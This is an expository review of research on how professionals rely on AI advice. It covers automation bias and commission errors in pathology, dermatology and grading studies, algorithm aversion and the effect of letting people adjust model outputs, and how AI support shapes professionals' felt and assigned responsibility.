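Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they treated automation bias as a problem of attention, with people especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. A busy pilot might stop cross-checking an instrument that the computer also monitors, even if they don't believe the computer is infallible.

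Following a wrong suggestion can also be reasonable. In the earlier example, the software was much more accurate than the loan officer's own judgement. An officer who almost always follows this software will approve some bad loans, but would approve more without it. This reliance is justified, but it becomes automation bias when the officer ignores evidence that should have changed the decision, such as a payslip showing half the income that the software used.

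To separate these cases, researchers compare what the person would have answered alone with what the AI suggested:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is right at first** | They agree | Switching to the AI's answer is a commission error |
| **The person is wrong at first** | Switching corrects the mistake | Neither answer helps |

A count of commission errors includes some justified reliance, because a sensible person using a system that is usually right will sometimes switch to a wrong answer it gives.

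### The pathology experiment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted commission errors among 28 people who routinely work with tissue samples: 25 pathologists, two trainee pathologists and one other member of staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

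The participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with a real AI system's estimate beside each one. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Overall, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

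To count commission errors, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They took this threshold from one common sequencing method, which requires 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, an expert who first says 22%, sees the AI's estimate of 35% and then says 30% has made a commission error.

The 28 participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, they moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The reported automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 new errors divided by all 560 estimates.

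This rate understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many in which a commission error was impossible. In those cases, the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If experts had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice in 190 cases, a hypothetical figure, they would have given in 20% of the time.

This calculation becomes more misleading as the AI becomes more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Even if the pathologists had followed every wrong prediction, the calculation would have given a rate of only 2.3%.

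The 38 errors may also include some that the AI didn't cause. People's estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 22% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate also happened to be above 25%, this change would count as a commission error. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

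There were 19 commission errors with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors seemed to be worse with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the true figure, compared with 19.4 without it. But each average covers only 19 estimates, which varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, and found a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54. But if an expert first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, that rise only changes the expert's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. This change seems too small to explain why the errors became so much larger.

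More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues divided them into four groups, from under five years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. The estimate for the least experienced group is uncertain because that group had only two members.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of mammograms in which experience gave limited protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

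These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that gives clearer evidence of harm because it had a baseline. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

Participants in the pathology experiment rated their confidence in every estimate on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimates was associated with slightly lower reliance on the AI, by 0.03, while each extra point in the estimates made with AI was associated with higher reliance, by 0.08. Rosbach and colleagues treated confidence in the unaided estimates as a measure of self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a task.

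Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to follow it more, but following it could also make them feel reassured. Participants gave the rating when they submitted their final estimate, so someone who had just moved close to the AI's figure may have felt surer because their estimate now agreed with it.

### Doctors and language models

A language model can give a doctor reasons and sources as well as an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of sources using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change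 their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, doctors changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

In 48 cases the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of these cases, or 35%. The pathology experiment's method would give a rate of only 2%, because it would divide the same 17 answers by all 736.

When CORA disagreed with them, these doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that they would almost never have done so if they had simply been deferring to the system. The doctors' choices seem to have depended largely on the citations. They gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong one, but in only two of the 25 where they judged that none did.

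Whether those 15 changes were automation bias is debatable. The doctors had looked at the evidence, and if a passage really did appear to support the wrong answer, changing their minds was reasonable. But some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source too generously. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the sources appeared to support the answer.

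Experiments on commission errors must include enough wrong AI answers to measure those errors, so they may not reflect ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell which doctors' notes came from consultations with the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They found no sign that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments directly, but this doesn't show what doctors did when it was wrong.

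These experiments also mostly leave out omission errors. The pathology system gave an estimate for every image and CORA answered every question, so no one could take a lack of output to mean that nothing needed attention. But a recruiter who never reads the applications that an AI filter removed could make an omission error with each one.

### Ignoring good advice

Professionals also reject AI suggestions that would have helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who had the model may have dismissed good answers or asked questions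 that produced worse ones.

Later trials were more favourable to doctors using AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors scored higher with AI than without it in a 2025 trial on managing patients' care and a 2026 trial on diagnosis. Doctors working with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either trial.

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists made both kinds of mistake at once. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had noticed something different. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

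People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already expect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* lists it among the ways algorithms can affect clinical decisions. Suppose a benefits official expects young claimants to be dishonest. The official follows nine out of ten fraud warnings about young people but only three out of ten about older people, although the warnings are equally accurate. If each group receives the same number of warnings, the official follows 60% overall, which might look like careful judgement even though the official is favouring warnings that confirm a prejudice.

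The Virginia judges who were lenient towards young defendants with high risk scores may be a real example of selective adherence, although they may also have had a good reason. Many judges think youth makes a crime less blameworthy, and a risk score doesn't measure blameworthiness. Selective adherence is clearly a mistake only if the person's expectations are wrong or irrelevant to the decision.

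### Teachers correcting grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals treat the same mistake differently when they think it came from AI. They randomly assigned 1,339 teachers in Greece to one of four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw a student's work in their own subject with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a label attributing the grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

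The grade was always wrong. For some teachers, a checklist marked four of the student's five answers as correct, so the work deserved 8 and the grade was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the right grade on average, while those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.58 points away. The difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the colleague group's average. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of that average.

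The label therefore explains only a small part of the problem. The teachers had a checklist that made the right grade easy to work out, yet they left nearly half of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. Some may have disagreed with the checklist's simple arithmetic, but many were probably influenced by seeing the 5, whoever they thought it came from.

When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the right grade with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label. A general tendency to defer to AI should have appeared with both lenient and strict grades, so these teachers seem to have deferred more to AI than to a colleague only when the grade was too strict.

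Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent. They calculate that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This explanation is shaky because teachers still rated the AI as less able than the colleague, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh, and it isn't clear how a lower rating would make them defer more. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grade, so some may have rated the AI in a way that justified leaving its grade unchanged.

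Most of the teachers said they did not want to use AI for grading, but Megalokonomou told PsyPost that their "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

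### What it costs to say no

A professional who rejects AI advice may have to write a justification, and may also feel less sure. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied the second effect in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems*. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. After a short conversation, participants decided how much money to give another player. They predicted how much that player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and could revise their answer.

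People were less confident after receiving the advice, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it, so someone could keep the same answer but be less certain of it.

Every participant received conflicting advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have changed without it. The people who rejected the advice may also have started out more confident, which would have left more room for their confidence to fall. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14% of the confident ones moved towards the advice, compared with 48% of the less confident. The participants were also guessing how generous a stranger had been, which is a very different task from prescribing a drug.

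Some loss of confidence is also reasonable. A doctor who prescribes 50 mg after a usually reliable system recommends 30 mg should be a little less sure than before, even if 50 mg is still the better choice. The disagreement is a reason to look again at the patient's file.

The doubt that comes with overriding an AI becomes a problem if professionals start following its recommendations to avoid that feeling. Following the system would also spare the doctor any paperwork. If the doctor did this often enough, they might stop overriding recommendations that were clearly wrong. The experiment didn't test this, and Salvador notes that it doesn't show how long the drop in confidence lasts.

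Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that social pressure can also make people adopt an algorithm's advice. An organisation gives a system some legitimacy by installing it, so rejecting the system's advice can feel like going against the organisation. The recruiting director who had to defend any choice of candidate that differed from the AI's described something similar. A person under this pressure could be certain the AI is wrong and still follow it.

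### Does feeling in control protect people?

Feeling in control could protect professionals from automation bias by making them willing to disagree with the AI. It could also hide the bias, if professionals who feel in charge see no need to check its advice. The pathology experiment offers some support for both possibilities, although it measured confidence, not a sense of control. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more.

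Confidence is most likely to protect people when it comes from skill they have tested without the AI. Confidence gained while using the AI may partly come from the AI itself. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, though less so when they were told immediately whether each decision was correct. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked members of the public difficult questions and gave some of them access to AI answers that were deliberately wrong. Those with access were right about a third as often as those without, but nearly twice as confident.

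The feeling of control is probably least useful against omission errors. A doctor who sees a recommendation of 300 mg can notice that it differs from the usual dose and refuse it. But when a system fails to flag an allergy, the doctor sees nothing to disagree with, so she still feels in charge. The recruiter who didn't check whom her filter removed also saw nothing to disagree with.

A direct test would ask doctors to rate their sense of control after each of several cases, including some where the AI gives a wrong recommendation and some where it fails to give a needed warning. If feeling in control protects doctors from automation bias, they should make fewer errors in the cases where they felt most in control. If the feeling hides the bias from them, they should give high ratings even in the cases where they followed a wrong recommendation or missed an allergy that was in the file.

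## Does having control make professionals accept AI?

People are often more willing to use an AI system when they can change its output. But most of the evidence comes from students and online volunteers, and the effect depends on the kind of control and on what people would use instead. Researchers have also measured acceptance in different ways, including whether people choose a system, how far they follow its advice, whether they trust it and whether they enjoy the work. Control can affect one of these without affecting the others.

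This research grew out of work on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it make fewer mistakes than humans. Participants tended to think algorithms weigh information more consistently but humans are better at spotting exceptions. The researchers therefore wondered whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they thought it was wrong.

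### The forecasting experiments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested the effect of control with forecasting tasks. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked, from 1 to 100, in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 ranks on average.

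One group had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own, made without seeing the model's. Only 32% chose the model. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 ranks, and 76% chose it. In a third group, anyone who chose the model could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it.

A second experiment, in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, gave similar results. The share of people who chose to use the model rose from 47% when they couldn't change its forecasts to 75% when they could move each forecast by up to five places, and 77% when they could overrule ten forecasts.

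The third experiment returned to the maths test and varied the size of the adjustment among 816 people:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Participants who chose the model | Average distance from the model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 ranks | 68% | 1.33 ranks |
| 5 ranks | 71% | 2.61 ranks |
| 10 ranks | 71% | 5.00 ranks |

The differences between the last three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Yet a person who can move a forecast by only 2 ranks has very little outcome control. Even by moving every forecast in the right direction, they could reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, not greater control.

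In the two maths-test experiments, people who could adjust the model made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. But in the airline experiment, those who could overrule ten forecasts did no better than those who could change nothing. Some made large changes that cancelled out the benefit of using the model. In a fourth experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, kept more confidence in the model after learning about its errors and were more willing to use it again.

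These experiments did not measure how much control people felt they had, so a stronger sense of agency is only one possible explanation. Being able to adjust a forecast is also better than having to use it unchanged, because anyone who likes the model's figure can leave it alone. This explains the popularity of a 10-rank adjustment better than that of a 2-rank adjustment, which gives people almost no advantage. The wording of the choice may also have contributed. Participants who couldn't change the forecasts chose whether to "use only" the model's estimates, while the others chose whether to use them with adjustments "if need be", which sounds less drastic.

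### Do other experiments find the same?

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the idea on a different task. They asked 280 participants to predict hourly bike rentals from factors such as the temperature and the time of day. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. 51% of participants chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. The result is very close to the original one.

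Half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each factor. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't see the graphs, which was not a significant difference. But participants saw the graphs only once, before they started predicting, and may not have studied them.

A third group received every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their predictions were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with 110 for those with the 50-bike limit and 128 for those offered the fixed model. All three groups would have done better by accepting the model's predictions unchanged. Control helped people mainly by making them less likely to predict without the model, which was even less accurate.

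Cheng and Chouldechova compared outcome control with process control, a say in how the system is built or configured. They repeated part of the original research on two online platforms and only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion. Letting people choose which algorithm to train also reduced it, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Giving people both outcome control and process control worked no better than either alone. They also stress that such results are difficult to reproduce.

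People seem to need some control, but giving them a second kind adds little to their acceptance. It is less clear why choosing the algorithm increased acceptance and changing its inputs didn't. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research in which people who helped select a forecasting model were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. People don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst, so helping to choose may give them a real reason to trust the result.

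### Control by a colleague

A professional may also accept AI because somebody else has control over it. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to play a team leader and rate each of three job applicants before and after seeing a recommendation from a fictional system called TalentMatchPro. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the recommendation and 1 means adopting it.

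| What participants were told or could do | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| They received the system's recommendation | 0.06 |
| They first set its priorities and chose some of its inputs | 0.30 |
| A colleague had used the system to reach the recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had checked the system's recommendation | 0.33 |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the colleague's check had a significantly larger effect than the plain recommendation. The participants' own settings came close, and their effect didn't differ significantly from that of the two arrangements with a colleague. Weights varied widely within each group, so the results don't show that a colleague's control works better than one's own.

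Everyone in this experiment, including the group that Zysk and colleagues call "low control", had outcome control because they could give whatever final rating they liked. The settings also offered process control. Zysk and colleagues point out that Westphal and colleagues used a condition similar to this low-control one as an example of high control. Two experiments on "more control" can therefore disagree simply because the low-control condition in one is similar to the high-control condition in the other.

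The result for the colleague's check has a simpler explanation than control. A recommendation that an experienced colleague has confirmed as valid is probably better, so a team leader could sensibly follow it more closely without feeling that anyone had more control.

### When control competes with better results

At work, people may have to give up some control to get a better result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested this trade-off in three experiments. Its abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples it describes add up to 631.

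In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income and rated whether they would prefer a human expert or an algorithm to decide, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each adviser either left the final say to the participant or invested the money automatically, and each offered a return of either 3% or 21%. The average preference for the algorithm rose from 2.6 to 5.0 when it offered the higher return, but only from 3.5 to 4.0 when it left the final say to the participant.

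In the second experiment, participants received £1 to invest for real. The promised return still had a large effect, but control had no significant effect for either adviser. In the third, the expert or algorithm chose a romantic date, with a promised accuracy of 75% or 95%. Here control mattered more than accuracy. Having the final say raised the algorithm's rating by 1.7 points, while the higher accuracy raised it by 1.3.

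The small effect of control over investments partly reflects the size of the reward. A return of 21% is seven times as high as 3%, and few people would insist on a final say over £1. If the algorithm had offered 11% instead of 10%, control might have mattered more. The dating result shows how much the importance of control can vary with the decision, but we can't tell from it whether a doctor's choice of drug is more like choosing an investment or choosing a date.

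People in the dating experiment also valued the final say when the adviser was human, and it increased the expert's appeal about as much as the algorithm's. In *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen had already concluded from experiments with 1,192 people that acceptance depends on benefits and control, not on whether a human or a machine makes the decision. If so, the right to override an AI gives it an advantage over alternatives that can't be overridden, but not over a colleague whose advice a manager is also free to ignore.

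### More use, worse decisions

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the maths-test task again, but this time the 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The researchers picked almost identical forecasts and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points. The increase was more than 20 points in the original experiments, where people who rejected the model had to rely on their own forecasts. Some of those people may have been rejecting advice in general, or trusting their own judgement too much.

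Participants who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in their final answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41 for the others), but their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 ranks with adjustments and 17.4 without. They changed 64% of the forecasts with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes to the worst forecasts.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that adjustable models led to better forecasts. Control improved results when it persuaded people to use a good model instead of guessing, and worsened them when people would have used good forecasts anyway. Giving staff the right to adjust forecasts may therefore do more good than harm if they would otherwise ignore the system, but it may only add mistakes if they would use it anyway.

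The students, however, had no information beyond what the model used, so they had little basis for correcting it. A doctor who has examined the patient might make fewer harmful adjustments. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often made algorithmic forecasts worse by adjusting them.

### Autonomy, motivation and trust

Control can also affect how people feel about their work. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short flights, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery, and had seven seconds to choose the drone's response. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the nine flights that the drone could survive, the AI always left the right action available.

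People who had only one action available made almost no errors, since they couldn't pick a wrong one. But they felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. On a seven-point scale, their autonomy ratings were an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points lower than the other groups' after the first flight, and 0.6 to 0.9 points lower after the ninth. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much restrictions reduce people's sense of autonomy over months of work.

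Having two, four or six actions to choose from made no clear difference to how autonomous people felt. Similarly, the size of a permitted adjustment hardly mattered, although that finding was about whether people chose to use a system, not how they felt. In both cases, having some choice rather than none had a larger effect than having more choice.

Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues measured it by asking whether people had fun, which may not capture what keeps a doctor motivated. Among participants with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Autonomy may have improved their performance, but doing well may also have made them feel more autonomous, because they learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone.

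A survey gives a reason to doubt that feeling in control improves people's opinion of the AI itself. Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, questioned 312 people in China who had used AI to help build software but were not professional developers. Participants rated how freely they could interrupt the AI, modify its results and control the direction of its work, as well as how reliable they found the AI and how much they trusted it.

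In Gong and Gong's statistical model, a sense of agency could affect trust only by making the AI seem more reliable. The link from agency to perceived reliability had a strength of just 0.09, and the link from perceived reliability to trust had a strength of 0.72. The combined effect of agency on trust, which is the product of the two, was about 0.07 and not quite statistically significant. Feeling that one understood the AI's reasoning had a much stronger link with perceived reliability, at 0.60.

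The model had no direct path between felt agency and trust, so this result doesn't show that they are unrelated. Their correlation was 0.23, although agency and reliability had almost none. People who felt more in control may have trusted the AI a little more because they could fix its mistakes, without believing that it made fewer. Gong and Gong similarly suggest that agency may strengthen people's confidence in themselves more than their confidence in the AI.

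The bike-rental experiment measured whether people used a model and the survey measured whether they believed an AI was reliable, which may explain why the two seem to disagree about whether control or understanding matters more. In the experiment, people used the model more when they had control, but explanations didn't increase use. In the survey, perceived reliability was closely linked to understanding and hardly linked to felt agency. Someone might use a model they doubt because they can correct it. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, since people who already find an AI reliable may be more inclined to say that they understand it.

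### Is a token adjustment a form of manipulation?

If the size of the adjustment allowed hardly affects acceptance, an organisation could win acceptance while giving up almost no control. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose credit score is 60 or more, and lets loan officers move any score by up to 2 points. An officer can change the decision only for applicants who score between about 58 and 62. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that is about 4% of applicants. The officer has no outcome control over the other 96%, but may be much happier to use the system than if no adjustment were allowed.

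One answer is that everybody benefits. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew exactly how much they could change, chose the model freely and earned more money. A tight limit also kept them from making large mistakes. If loan officers would otherwise ignore a good system and make worse decisions, letting them make small adjustments helps the bank and its customers. It also gives officers a say in borderline cases, where their input is most useful.

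The opposing answer is that letting officers adjust a score makes them more likely to agree with the system without giving them a better reason to agree. They don't learn whether the system is any good from being able to move a score by 2 points. In the forecasting and bike-rental experiments, the model was better than most participants, so greater acceptance was usually an improvement. Nobody tested whether people would accept a model that was worse than they were just as readily if they could adjust it slightly. If they would, token control could lead staff to accept a system they should have rejected.

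The hiring experiment shows how an adjustment could involve outright deception. The participants who set TalentMatchPro's priorities had no effect on its recommendations, which the researchers had written in advance. Zysk and colleagues told them so afterwards, but an employer who installed settings that did nothing would have a strong reason not to tell staff. The deception would be manipulation even if it led staff to make better decisions, because they would be relying on a false belief about their influence.

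A small adjustment with an honestly stated limit is easier to defend, but officers might still overestimate its effect. The bank could check by telling them that the adjustment could have changed only 4% of last year's decisions. Officers who still wanted to use the system would be knowingly accepting a limited role. If many changed their minds, the bank would have won their acceptance partly through a misunderstanding.

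### What about professionals?

None of these experiments studied professionals doing their own jobs. Dietvorst and colleagues used a university laboratory and then Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Most later researchers recruited through similar platforms. Some participants had relevant experience. Among those who invested £1, 11% had a background in finance or a related field, but this isn't enough to show how financial professionals would respond. Zysk and colleagues did not describe their participants as recruiters.

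Such samples can show that control affects people's choices, but not how large the effect would be in a hospital or a bank. A professional may have information that the model lacks, which makes the right to intervene more valuable. Professionals may also have less freedom to refuse a system, since employers often expect them to use it. In that case, control might affect how carefully they use it more than whether they use it.

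There is evidence that professionals neglect algorithms, but not that having control would change this. Dietvorst and colleagues describe a survey by Fildes and Goodwin in which many of 149 professional forecasters either didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues discuss a similar reluctance in personnel selection in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*. An algorithm that combines information about applicants predicts performance better than a person who combines it in their head, but few organisations use one, partly because decision-makers fear that others will think less of them for it. A recruiter with this worry might want to adjust a score to show colleagues that a person made the decision.

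That concerns impact control, a say over how people use the output, and these experiments did not vary it. In the forecasting tasks, nobody else used the model's figures, which affected only the participant's bonus. The closest evidence is a study by de Vreede and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues describe. People who always saw an AI's advice performed better but felt less autonomous than people who could choose, for each decision, whether to see it. The study tested control over whether the decision-maker saw the advice, not over who else saw it or how they used it.

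An experiment with recruiters could test impact control directly. All of them would be free to choose any candidate, but only half could decide whether the AI's scores went into the candidates' files. The researchers could then let everyone choose whether to use the system for the next vacancy. If more of the recruiters who could leave out the scores chose to use the system than those who couldn't, impact control would have increased acceptance even though both groups had the same power over who got the job.

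## Does AI support change how responsible professionals feel, and are held?

Suppose a doctor prescribes 30 mg of penicillin because an AI system recommended it, and the patient gets worse because the dose was too low. The doctor may or may not feel responsible. The family may blame the doctor, the hospital or the company that built the system, and a court may order one of them to pay damages. Feeling responsible, being blamed and being legally liable don't always go together. A doctor can feel guilty about harm that nobody could have foreseen, or feel untroubled while a family is furious. Habli, Lawton and Porter point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) that someone can also be morally accountable without being legally liable, and the reverse.

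### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility, both of which go back to Aristotle. The person must have controlled the decision or action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence.

Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation, and so controls the final choice and can understand what they are choosing.

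The doctor has less control over how the system interprets the data. For example, the record omits some of the fluid a patient loses, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. It might also act on a bizarre blood result that a doctor would put down to a sampling error. The doctor also knows less, because they often can't tell how the system arrived at a dose. Specialists treat sepsis in different ways, so there is no single agreed answer to compare the dose with.

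Habli and colleagues think this leaves doctors with two bad options. They can work out their own treatment every time, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly and have even less control and knowledge. In practice, a doctor can also check whether a dose is plausible without planning the whole treatment, and would notice the waterlogged patient. A slightly wrong dose would be much harder to catch.

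Ignorance doesn't excuse a professional who was negligent, such as a doctor who follows a recommendation to prescribe penicillin without reading that the patient is allergic to it. But if the hospital allows only two minutes per prescription, it shares the blame for the doctor's ignorance. Habli and colleagues want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers, although they don't think anyone involved fully meets the traditional conditions for being accountable for the system's decisions.

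### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

People worry that weakened control will make professionals feel too little responsibility, but also that they will get too much of the blame.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, used the term "moral buffer" for a psychological distance that lets people detach themselves ethically from their actions. She thought that a computer could create this distance by hiding the consequences of a decision, or by seeming like an authority that had made the decision. Most of her examples are weapons, but one is APACHE, a hospital tool for predicting when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who turned off life support after consulting it could think that the computer had made the decision. APACHE's designers meant it only for consultation, but Cummings feared that overworked staff who had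 often seen it make accurate recommendations would start to follow it by default.

Cummings was arguing about what could happen, and her evidence was indirect. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and 35% when they couldn't. But a doctor who consults APACHE may be standing beside the patient, so the finding may not apply. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But the students weren't describing their own decisions that a computer had influenced.

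*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite worry, that a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room did not directly display the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

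Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that the coverage focused much more on them than on the people who had designed the control room and managed the plant. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated aircraft that crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. These two famous accidents show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often this happens.

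Professionals can feel less responsible for a decision and still be blamed for it. For example, a bank employee who passes on an automated refusal may feel that it had nothing to do with them, while the customer blames them for it. The employee is held accountable for more than they have authority over, which is called an accountability-authority asymmetry. If the system turns out to be wrong and people blame the employee for its mistake, the employee becomes a "moral crumple zone".

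### What doctors say about their own responsibility

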